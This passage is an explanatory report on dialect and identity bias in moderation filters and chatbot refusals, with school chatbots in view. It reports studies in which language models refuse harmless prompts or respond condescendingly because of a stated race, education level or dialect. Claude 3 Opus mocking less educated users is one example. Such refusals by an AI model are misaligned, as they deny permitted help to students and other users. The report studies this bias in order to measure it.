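One reply is that true abuse is too rare to explain most of the difference. The researchers who built the mixed dataset estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. The classifier trained on that dataset labelled about 29% of the AAE users' tweets and about 14% of the others hateful or abusive. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the flags in both groups were wrong, and a real difference in abuse could account for only a small part of the 15-point difference.

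The false positive rates from Sap and colleagues are also less open to the objection, because they count only tweets that crowdworkers had judged inoffensive. The crowdworkers may have judged some harmless AAE tweets offensive, but that would have left wrongly flagged tweets out of the count, so the true rate for AAE could be higher.

Davidson and colleagues tried to compare more similar content by looking only at tweets that contained the reclaimed slur, and then only at tweets that contained a common sexist insult. Most of the differences shrank and a few reversed. The keyword classifier labelled 57.8% of the AAE users' tweets with the slur as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned users' tweets. It labelled nearly all the rest in both groups as offensive, so a filter that blocked both labels would have stopped almost every tweet with the slur.

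However, the two words can explain at most about a quarter of the overall difference. The keyword classifier labelled 22.2% of the AAE users' tweets hateful or offensive and 8.4% of the others', a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Together, the two words were at most 3.3 points more common in the AAE users' tweets, so they would add no more than that to the difference even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either one. Other swear words may account for much of the rest.

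Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effect of swearing from that of grammar. They trained two classifiers on the keyword and mixed datasets and ran them on tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. They then used a program to replace the swear words in about 6,000 of these tweets with inoffensive words of similar meaning. This reduced the percentage of tweets labelled hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30%. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the reduction depended on how they chose the replacements.

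To study grammar, Harris and colleagues sorted AAE tweets by four types of construction, including the markers that AAE speakers put before verbs. The classifiers treated all four types similarly, and they concluded that grammar had little effect. Since all these tweets were in AAE, the comparison does not rule out a small effect of AAE grammar in general. Still, it suggests that "She be tired after school" is much less likely to be wrongly flagged than a casual swear word.

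None of these studies included students' messages. Students probably swear less when they ask a chatbot about *Macbeth* than adults do on Twitter, so the difference between dialects should be smaller in homework questions. It may be larger in personal messages or creative writing.

### Other kinds of text and later classifiers

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, on 500 tweets, the captions of 634 YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of spoken interviews. The reviews each had one speaker and covered highly acclaimed films, which reduced the differences in content. They also tested three programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

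The researchers counted expressions from a dictionary of AAE in each text instead of estimating its dialect. A fifth of the tweets with none of these expressions scored at least 0.25 on Perspective, while a fifth of those with one or more scored at least 0.55. In all three kinds of text, those with more of the expressions tended to score higher on Perspective, even after the researchers controlled for swearing, other vocabulary and parts of speech. The differences were smaller in film reviews than on Twitter, and they mattered less when the cut-off score was high.

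The team also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In 77% of the 243 pairs from the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more of the listed expressions, and in 12% it had fewer. In the film reviews, the figures were 48% and 37%. These figures include results from the three programs that do not measure toxicity. Many of the pairs were probably not paraphrases, because the test for similar meaning was loose.

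The dictionary is a further weakness because it evidently includes many phrases that are not specific to AAE. In the interviews, Black and white speakers both used about one listed expression per sentence. Longer sentences also tend to contain more listed expressions. The study is therefore better evidence that certain expressions raise toxicity scores than that AAE speakers get higher scores in conversation.

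Unlike Harris and colleagues, Resende and colleagues found that swearing made little difference to their results, which did not change significantly when they left out every sentence with a swear word. Spelling can also affect a score. In one of their examples, Detoxify gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.76, perhaps because "fuhgit" looks like an obscenity. This is a single invented example, but a student who spells by ear could have the same problem.

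In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a free and widely used classifier trained on online comments, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues. On average, the model scored the AAE tweets as 1.8 times as toxic (0.28 compared with 0.15). For "identity hate", meaning attacks on a group, the ratio was 8.8, although both averages were below 0.05. For threats, the category closest to the violence filters in schools, the averages were 0.008 for AAE tweets and 0.006 for white-aligned ones.

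Half of the AAE tweets scored about 0.05 or less, so a typical one was not close to being flagged. A minority with high scores raised the average to 0.28. The model still flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets at every cut-off between the two extremes.

Ghimire calls these shares false positive rates, but he assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and nobody had checked. The objection about content therefore applies fully. One of his AAE examples is just "Smh", short for "shaking my head", which people can use in any dialect. He did not test the newer model that the developers of toxic-bert now recommend.

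### How dialect becomes a cue for abuse

The bias probably begins with the people who label the training data. In the keyword dataset, the correlation between a tweet's estimated AAE probability and the label "offensive" was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the mixed dataset, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. The crowdworkers who labeled the tweets saw only the text, not who wrote it or to whom.

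Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect or race would change how crowdworkers labeled tweets. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the text, another was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was also told the author's likely race. Workers judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

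Workers given no extra information judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% among workers who knew the likely dialect and 30.1% among those who knew the author's likely race. Knowing the likely race also made workers less likely to find a tweet offensive themselves, but knowing the dialect had no significant effect on this.

The instructions may have contributed to these results, because besides naming the dialect, they told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE and gave examples. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white, so the experiment provides little evidence of how AAE speakers would label the same tweets. It does show that labels for the same text depend partly on what annotators know.

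Toxicity ratings also depend on annotators' attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could wrongly block a Black student's harmless message and fail to detect abuse directed at that student.

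Choosing annotators for their expertise may not prevent dialect bias. In the study by Davidson and colleagues, the classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists still labelled AAE users' tweets sexist about twice as often as other users' tweets. Crowdworkers can also live far from speakers of the dialect they judge, and 48% of those who labelled the mixed dataset were in Venezuela.

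The way researchers collect tweets adds to the problem. Some terms on the hate speech list are common in AAE, so searching for them brought in a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, mostly ones with swear words or slurs. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that crowdworkers had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the keyword dataset's test portion as toxic, compared with 71% in the mixed dataset. A classifier trained on such data can score well in tests by treating AAE words as signs of abuse.

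Developers also use similar filters to clean the training text for the language models behind chatbots. Deas and colleagues compared C4, a large collection of web pages, with and without its creators' filter, which removed pages containing banned words. The filter cut pages classified as AAE by 37%, from about 447,000 to 281,000, and the whole collection by about 8%. Their checks with native speakers suggest that many of these pages were not AAE, so the figures are approximate.

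The team also tested 16 automated filters that developers use to select training text, including toxicity filters. Most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in AAE. Even before filtering, AAE made up only about 0.1% of the pages in C4. A language model trained on the filtered text will have had few examples of AAE, and some of those will be song lyrics rather than the AAE students ordinarily use.

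Bias can enter again when developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. A separate model, called a reward model, scores possible answers by predicting human preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matching texts in AAE and in white Americans' English. The reward models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on average for AAE, and they often scored the AAE version lower. Training with these scores could make a chatbot less likely to write AAE, but the study did not measure whether it makes a chatbot refuse students who write it.

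### Early attempts at repair

Xia and colleagues used adversarial training to try to keep a classifier from relying on dialect. One part of the model converts a tweet into a set of numbers, and a second part uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive. A third part, the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. Training adjusts the first part until the adversary's predictions are little better than chance, while keeping the predictions of abuse as accurate as possible.

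With the mixed dataset, the method reduced the false positive rate for abuse in AAE tweets from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the keyword dataset, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, though that test had only 49 harmless AAE tweets. Further training removed more information about dialect but eventually made the classifier much worse at detecting abuse, probably because many of the same words indicate both dialect and abuse.

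In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several other methods on the mixed dataset. One trains the classifier alongside a second model that uses only dialect, to make the classifier rely less on dialect. Others discard training examples that are too easy for a classifier, since it can often label these from a single word. The team also tried correcting the labels.

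To correct the labels, the team had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, rewrite tweets in African American English (AAE) into white-aligned English. If crowdworkers had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, the team changed the label to harmless. They changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and, on average, agreed with 84% of them.

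| Method | False positive rate for AAE tweets | Black authors' flag rate minus white authors', in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Training alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Keeping only the hardest third of the examples | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Correcting the labels | 12.7% | 3.7 |

The last column comes from a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race. Keeping only the hardest examples lowered the false positive rate for AAE but hardly changed the difference between Black and white authors. Correcting the labels reduced both the rate and the difference the most, though the classifier still flagged 10.6% of the Black authors' tweets and 6.9% of the white authors'.

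Zhou and colleagues warn against using their rewriting method in real systems, because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE and can produce toxic text. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets. Relabeling is difficult for a school supplier that buys a finished classifier, since the supplier may have no access to the training data or the original labels.

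## Paired-prompt tests of moderation filters

In the studies of tweets, posts in AAE and posts in white-aligned English may have differed in content. Paired prompts avoid this problem because both versions make the same request, so the topic cannot explain why a filter flags only one of them. Researchers also don't have to estimate the writer's dialect.

Filters treat the two versions alike in most pairs, so only the split pairs provide information about dialect. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the filter flags only the dialect version, *c* the number in which it flags only the Standard English version, and *n* the total number of pairs. The dialect gap, as a share of all pairs, is:

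(*b* − *c*) / *n*

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 harmless questions, each written in both a dialect and Standard English. The filter flags only the dialect version of six questions and only the Standard English version of one, so the gap is 0.5 percentage points. If dialect made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one flagged in each of these seven pairs, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur one time in eight. A thousand pairs are therefore too few to establish a gap of this size.

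Paired-prompt tests require someone to write a dialect version of each prompt. The second version must keep the meaning of the first and still read like something a speaker of the dialect would write.

### Three filters and five dialects

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran a paired test of text filters for image generators. They started with 4,616 Standard English prompts. Of these, 2,400 were harmless and came from the captions of a public photo collection. The other 2,216 came from a published set of risky image prompts.

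GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, rewrote the prompts in AAE, Indian English, Jamaican English, Singaporean English and Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans. This produced 23,080 dialect versions. The model refused to rewrite some of the most graphic prompts, and the team kept only prompts that it had rewritten in all five dialects.

The team then tested three filters. NSFW-T is a free classifier that scores a prompt between 0 and 1, with a cut-off of 0.5. LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts and flags it if it is close enough to one of them. OpenAI's Moderation API is the service that Skill Struck runs on student messages. The table gives the percentage of prompts each filter flagged.

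| Variety | NSFW-T, harmless | LatentGuard, harmless | OpenAI, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.6 | 3.8 | 0.21 | 71.6 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| AAE | 32.4 | 8.1 | 0.09 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano English | 43.8 | 2.8 | 0.21 | 76.1 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean English | 21.3 | 8.6 | 0.25 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
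| Indian English | 15.7 | 1.3 | 0.17 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0 | 6.5 | 0.17 | 73.2 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate was 15.58% for Standard English, 43.75% for Chicano English and 32.37% for African American English. The rate for Indian English was almost the same as for Standard English, and the rate for Jamaican English was 7.5 percentage points lower. NSFW-T gave a score of 0.15 to a harmless Standard English prompt that described a train at dusk with "headlights and interior lights glowing". The Chicano English version, which had "inside lights all glowing and stuff", scored 0.93.

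OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard English and between two and six in each dialect. These results rule out a gap anywhere near as large as NSFW-T's, but a small gap is still possible. Five extra flags in a dialect would have doubled the rate, but five split pairs would be too few to rule out chance. A doubling from 0.2% would still matter to students, who could expect 0.8 wrong flags in 200 messages instead of 0.4.

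The same filter detected less of the harmful content in four of the five dialects. Detection fell by 4.6 percentage points for Jamaican English, 3.1 for AAE, 1.9 for Chicano English and 1.5 for Singaporean English, and did not clearly change for Indian English. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in German and Arabic. Detection fell by 7.7 points from Standard German to Bavarian and by 2.5 points from standard to Egyptian Arabic, while false positives did not reliably change.

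OpenAI's filter detected only 30% of the "harmful" prompts in Standard English, partly because more than a third of them concerned cartoon characters, logos or politics, for which the filter has no category. Self-harm was not one of the study's 14 categories, so the study did not test whether the filter is more likely to miss a student's distress when the student writes in dialect.

The team also tested two safeguards that alter the picture instead of blocking the prompt. With PromptGuard, which adds a hidden safety prompt to the user's text, about 20% of the pictures from harmless Standard English prompts strayed noticeably from the request, compared with 40% to 50% for the dialects. The other safeguard, which steers the picture while it forms, had rates of about 1% or less for every variety. The measure is rough, since a change of style or layout can also count as straying. A student who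 got the wrong picture would have no sign that a safeguard had caused it.

### Over-flagging and under-detection

LatentGuard's errors were on harmless prompts. Its false positive rate rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for AAE and Singaporean English and by nearly 3 for Jamaican English, but fell for Indian English. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful dialect prompts, but a filter should flag harmful prompts.

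NSFW-T probably needs different remedies for AAE and Chicano English. For AAE, the false positive rate and the detection rate both rose by about 17 points. The filter separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, but behaved as if AAE had a lower cut-off. Raising the cut-off for AAE might correct this, provided the filter could recognise the dialect. For Chicano English, the false positive rate rose by 28 points and the detection rate by less than 5, so the filter became much worse at telling harmful from harmless prompts, which a higher cut-off would probably not correct.

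*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* argues that over-flagging and under-detection both occur because filters classify messages by their words instead of by what the messages do. For example, a request that a child keep a secret from a parent may contain no suspicious word. The paper also warns that making a filter less sensitive to spare harmless messages in a dialect leaves its speakers less protected from abuse.

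The paper acknowledges that most evidence of over-flagging comes from speakers of English dialects, while most evidence of under-detection comes from speakers of languages with little training data. Kim and colleagues found both errors for AAE, but in different filters. NSFW-T flagged too many harmless AAE prompts, and OpenAI's filter missed slightly more of the harmful ones.

### Dialect compared with misspelling

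Filters might flag dialect only because it is unfamiliar. If so, they should also flag other unusual text, including misspellings. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typing errors to the Standard English prompts.

For a fair comparison, the researchers needed typos that changed a prompt about as much as the dialect did. They measured the change with CLIP, a model that turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each pair, a program measured how far apart the lists for the Standard English and dialect versions were, then adjusted the number of typos in the Standard English version until its list had moved about that far. The researchers repeated this with five sets of random typos and subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect.

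Typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point on average, whichever dialect they were matched to. Versions of the train prompt with typos scored no higher than 0.16, compared with 0.93 for the Chicano English version.

LatentGuard, by contrast, seems to penalise unfamiliar text in general. Typos matched to AAE raised its false positive rate by 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 points for AAE itself. Typos matched to Jamaican English raised it by 5.2 points, about twice as much as the dialect did.

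With OpenAI's filter, typos raised the false positive rate by at most 0.23 percentage points, or five to six extra flags in 2,400 prompts. They also made the filter detect less harmful content. Unfamiliar spelling could account for about 60% of the drop in detection for Jamaican English and 40% for AAE.

The typo test does not separate dialect from informality. The harmless Standard English prompts were terse lists of photographic terms, while many of the dialect versions were chatty. "And stuff" appears in both an AAE and a Chicano English example, although teenagers who speak neither dialect also use it. The study did not include a third version in casual Standard English, which would have shown how much of NSFW-T's response was due to informality. The tweet studies had an advantage here because they compared two kinds of informal English.

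Another uncertainty is whether GPT-5.4 kept the meaning of the prompts when it rewrote them. To check, the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the dialect versions back into Standard English. OpenAI's filter gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict in 98.9% of pairs, and another model judged that 98.5% had the same content. The lowest figure, 93.2%, was for harmless prompts in Chicano English. In most of the remaining pairs, the judge changed its answer when the order of the texts changed, so a shift in meaning cannot explain a gap of 28 points.

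Back-translation cannot show that the dialect is authentic, because a caricature of AAE would also translate back correctly. No native speakers checked the prompts, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that the text represents any community. The study also included no student messages and no Aboriginal English. Its rates are for picture descriptions, which differ from questions about fractions in topic and style.

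### How many dialect examples a filter needs

Kim and colleagues also retrained the kind of model that NSFW-T is built on, using different mixtures of Standard English and dialect prompts. They kept the total number of training prompts constant and repeated the training ten times for each mixture. They put all six versions of each prompt in the same set, either training or test, so that the model could not score well on a test prompt because it had been trained on the same prompt in another dialect.

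When the training data was entirely in Standard English, the false positive rates for the dialects differed from the Standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. With 0.5% of the data in dialect, the average difference was 5.2 points. With 1% or more, it was at most about 0.2 points. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 1% is about 40 dialect prompts, or eight for each dialect.

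The team then tried balanced sampling. A classifier learns from small batches of examples, and if dialect prompts make up 0.5% of the data, most batches contain none. Balanced sampling fills each batch with roughly equal numbers of prompts from 12 groups, one harmful and one harmless for each of the six varieties, so the same few dialect prompts appear repeatedly during training.

When 0.5% of the data was in dialect, balanced sampling reduced the average gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points. A more complicated method that also gives extra weight to the group with the most errors reduced it to 2.9. Neither improvement is certain, because the results varied widely between training runs and some runs had almost no gap to begin with.

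A school's filter would probably need far more than 40 dialect examples. The retrained classifiers were more than 99.9% accurate for most mixtures, which suggests that the task was unusually easy. The harmless and harmful prompts came from different sources, and the harmless ones were full of camera terms. The same model also wrote all the dialect versions in both the training and test sets, while students' writing varies much more. Even so, the experiment supports the explanation that filters over-flag a dialect because they were trained on too few harmless examples of it.

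### Identity words, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

Moderation filters may flag some harmless messages because of single words, whatever their grammar. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Lost in Moderation* by sending more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services (Perspective and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft) between March and August 2024. They took equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from each of four research collections. The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each service flagged.

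| Service | Mostly machine-written statements about groups | Long online comments | Short social media posts | Posts involving stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.6 | 17.1 | 41.1 | 9.0 |
| Amazon | 7.2 | 7.5 | 44.2 | 12.9 |
| Google | 39.1 | 58.4 | 76.8 | 50.3 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 | 20.4 | 61.2 | 32.0 |
| Perspective | 1.2 | 3.3 | 42.3 | 21.8 |

These rates are far higher than the 0.21% that Kim and colleagues found for OpenAI's filter. The main reason is probably the text, since a harmless post in a hate speech collection is much more likely than a photo caption to contain an insult or a slur. OpenAI has also released a new moderation model since the audit, and the Microsoft service was a different product from the filter with four severity levels described earlier. The table shows how strongly a false positive rate depends on the kind of text, and it should not be used to predict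 rates for homework.

The balance between over-flagging and missing hateful texts also varied with the type of text. OpenAI's filter over-flagged most on short social media posts, where it missed only 8.9% of the hateful texts. It missed 53.4% of them among posts involving stereotypes, which often express hate without slurs.

Some services had particular trouble with texts that mention a group. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

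To isolate the effect of identity words, Hartmann and colleagues replaced each of 34 words for marginalised groups with a word for a dominant group, so that "Being gay is great" became "Being straight is great". Any difference in score comes from the swapped word. "Gay" had one of the largest effects, with sentences scoring 0.24 higher on average than those with "straight". Words such as "Black" and "woman" had small effects, and some services scored sentences about Latino people lower than the matching sentences about white people. OpenAI's filter was the least affected overall.

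Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives to find out what had caused them. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% to 27% of the errors, depending on the service. Counter-speech, which challenges hateful statements and often quotes them, made up 6% to 9%, and reclaimed slurs made up as much as 10%. A student who quotes a racist law in a history essay to condemn it is writing something close to counter-speech.

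Between 1% and 7% of the errors fell into the category for dialects such as AAE. This figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often the services flag harmless dialect texts. Calculating that false positive rate would require the number of such texts in the collections, which the researchers did not count. Some AAE posts may also have gone into the category for reclaimed slurs. The audit is therefore much better evidence about words than about dialect grammar. The labels are also uncertain, since the two readers judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful.

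Newer filters still often flag harmless uses of these words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five freely available systems on harmless English sentences that resemble hate speech, such as counter-speech and neutral mentions of a group. The larger version of Qwen3Guard, a 2025 filter built on a language model, did best but flagged 26% of them. PolyGuard, another recent filter, flagged 61%, more than a simple word list (53%). The smaller version of Qwen3Guard flagged about half of the reclaimed slurs and nearly two-thirds of the counter-speech.

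Ordinary swearing can be easier for filters to classify than reclaimed slurs. The same paper cites a 2021 test in which four classifiers correctly identified almost all harmless swearing as harmless, but only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. A likely reason is that harmless swearing is common in training data, while reclaimed slurs appear there mostly as insults.

### Llama Guard, Azure and other current filters

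Comparable paired tests of dialect are hard to find for many current filters, including Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Meta's Llama Guard. Llama Guard is a language model that reads a message together with a list of forbidden categories and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Internally, it gives each answer a score. If *s* is the score for "safe" and *u* the score for "unsafe", the filter's confidence that a message is unsafe is:

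*e*^*u* / (*e*^*s* + *e*^*u*)

When the scores are equal, the confidence is 50%. When *u* is three points higher, it is already 95%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine filters of this type on 12 collections of text, none of which was designed to test dialect. Llama Guard 3 made most of its predictions with over 90% confidence, including many that were wrong. On users' messages, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points. A school that raised the cut-off from 50% to 90% might therefore release few of the messages such a filter had wrongly flagged.

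*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest test of current filters on a nonstandard variety of English. The team ran 13 filters, including Azure AI Content Safety, OpenAI's filter and two versions of Llama Guard, on 1,341 messages in Singlish. Singlish is the everyday English of Singapore and mixes in words from Malay, Tamil and Chinese languages. The team reported an F1 score for each filter, which combines the share of harmful messages that the filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100%.

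Llama Guard 3 scored 55% on Singlish, Llama Guard 4 scored 61%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored 82%. These scores reflect missed harmful messages more than wrongly flagged harmless ones, because 77% of the messages were harmful. A filter that flagged every message would have scored 87%. Llama Guard 3's 55% means it missed at least half of the harmful messages, even if it also flagged all the harmless ones.

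The test was also harder than ordinary use. About a fifth of the messages came from a program that searched for Singlish text filters would misclassify. The search used five filters, including Llama Guard 3, Azure's and OpenAI's, which partly explains those filters' low scores.

Chua and colleagues give one clear example of over-flagging. Singlish speakers joke about jumping onto the railway track to express frustration, and most of the filters treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. However, a filter might make the same mistake with a similar joke in Standard English, and the study had no Standard English versions for comparison.

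Training on local text can improve detection. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes a filter built for Singapore's government technology agency that did 14% better on Singlish than widely used moderation services. The filter's successor, described in *LionGuard 2* (2025), is available to developers through a government platform and can catch harmful local slang that OpenAI's filter misses.

Researchers could measure a dialect gap in false positives by writing a Standard English version of each of the roughly 310 harmless messages in the collection by Chua and colleagues. That would be enough pairs to detect a gap as large as NSFW-T's for Chicano English, but far too few to detect a gap of half a percentage point.

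## Experiments on refusals by the language model

The language model may refuse a message that passes the filters. Researchers have looked for unequal refusals in two ways. Some tell the model who is asking, usually in a short biography before the question, and keep everything in Standard English. Others write the request in a dialect without describing the user.

A student who writes "I'm Black. Is elimination the easiest method here?" states an identity, while one who writes "Elimination the easiest method here?" gives only a dialect cue, which the model may or may not associate with a group of speakers. Only the dialect cue can reveal a difference in refusal rates between dialects. Biographical statements still matter in schools because students sometimes volunteer them ("I'm new to English, can you explain photosynthesis?"). A chatbot that stores information about its users could also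 pass a description of the student to the model without the student noticing.

### Biographies placed before exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They also asked every question with no biography for comparison. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model chose none of the answers, so their figures include soft refusals.

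| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.19% | 0.03% |

The questions were the same in both columns, so the biographies must have caused the rise in refusals for Claude 3 Opus. The other two models showed no such rise, although both gave less educated users fewer correct answers on the misconception questions. The users in the last column had little education as well as limited English, so the table does not show which description had more effect on Claude's refusals.

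Many of Claude's refusals had little to do with safety. In one, it declined because the question seemed beyond the user's "life experiences in your small village". The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. Some replies imitated broken English, as in "I tink da monkey gonna learn". Claude also refused to answer some less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including anatomy, nuclear power and the September 11 attacks.

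A language model wrote most of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn are caricatures that may exaggerate the effect. A student who mentions being new to English gives the model a much milder description than these biographies do. The experiment shows that Claude 3 Opus could treat users very differently because of a biography, but not how often it treated real students this way.

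All three models were also nearly two years old or older by February 2026, when MIT News' *Study* presented the result as a finding about "leading AI models". Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the final version a month later.

### Stated identity in later models

A direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. The closest is an experiment on political questions in *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which put biographies such as "I am a Black man in my 40s" before survey questions from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The biographies combined race, gender, age, education and political views in 2,700 ways, but did not vary the user's command of English.

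On the first attempt, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. None of the five traits changed GPT-6 Luna's rate by more than five percentage points. Education also made little difference in the two Llama models, whose refusal rates differed by no more than about six points across levels of schooling. Political views changed Claude Haiku 5.5's rate the most. It refused 26% of prompts from conservative users and 12% from users with neutral views.

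The differences by race had no consistent direction. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refused 43% of prompts from users described as Indigenous and 25% to 31% of those from most other groups. Even on climate questions, it refused 9.3% of the Indigenous users' prompts and 2.2% of the white users'. Llama 4 Scout, a newer model, refused white users most often (11.9%) and Indigenous users almost as often (11.2%). Claude Haiku 5.5 also refused white users most often.

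These rates are a poor guide to how often a model refuses schoolwork, because it may have good reasons not to take sides in politics. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the abortion questions but only 2.5% of those on the war in Ukraine. All the refusal rates come from prompts with a biography, so we can use them to compare how the model treated different users, but not to tell whether including a biography makes refusal more likely.

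Other researchers give the model a persona, for example by telling it to answer as a Muslim or a disabled person would. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open-weight models. The models refused 1.37% of the time on average when deciding whether one sentence followed logically from another, and 14.68% of the time when rating how offensive a text was. Adding a persona often raised the refusal rate on the offensiveness task, and the "Black" and "white" personas drew the most refusals.

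Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less often than older ones, but Google's Gemma 2 models refused more often than the first Gemma models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas, because the choice of model and task mattered more. Most models almost never refused the logic task, which is much closer to ordinary schoolwork than the offensiveness task.

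A persona's age can also affect refusals. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), several models answered a survey about abortion stigma as 627 personas. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 8% to 10% of the personas in each run, more often when the persona was young, less educated or not white. No other model refused. The reason given in some refusals was that the request involved a minor. Nearly all users of a school chatbot are minors, so a system prompt that gives a student's age could conceivably cause similar refusals in health classes.

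Words for a group can also cause refusals when they describe someone other than the user. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of harmless English sentence-completion prompts that mentioned a "Black person" but none of the matching prompts in Swahili. A student writing about the civil rights movement could use the same words without describing themselves.

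### Stated identity and dialect in one experiment

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested stated identity and dialect together. They took about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". They asked two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, for a one-sentence response to each.

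The instruction came in six versions. Three were in Standard English and began with a biography, either "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" or the same words with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". Of the three without a biography, one was in Standard English, one in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") and one in Singlish ("Eh, I need help with this leh"). The Wikipedia text that followed was in Standard English in every version.

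Qwen refused none of its roughly 13,000 prompts, so all the evidence on refusals comes from Gemma. The table shows how often Gemma refused the 2,201 prompts in each version.

| Instruction | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black biography | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| White biography | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean biography | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| AAE, no biography | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
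| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

Changing "White" to "Black" in the biography raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points, after Haq and Saldías adjusted for how likely each sentence opening was to lead to a refusal. This is good evidence about Gemma, because only one word differed between the two versions.

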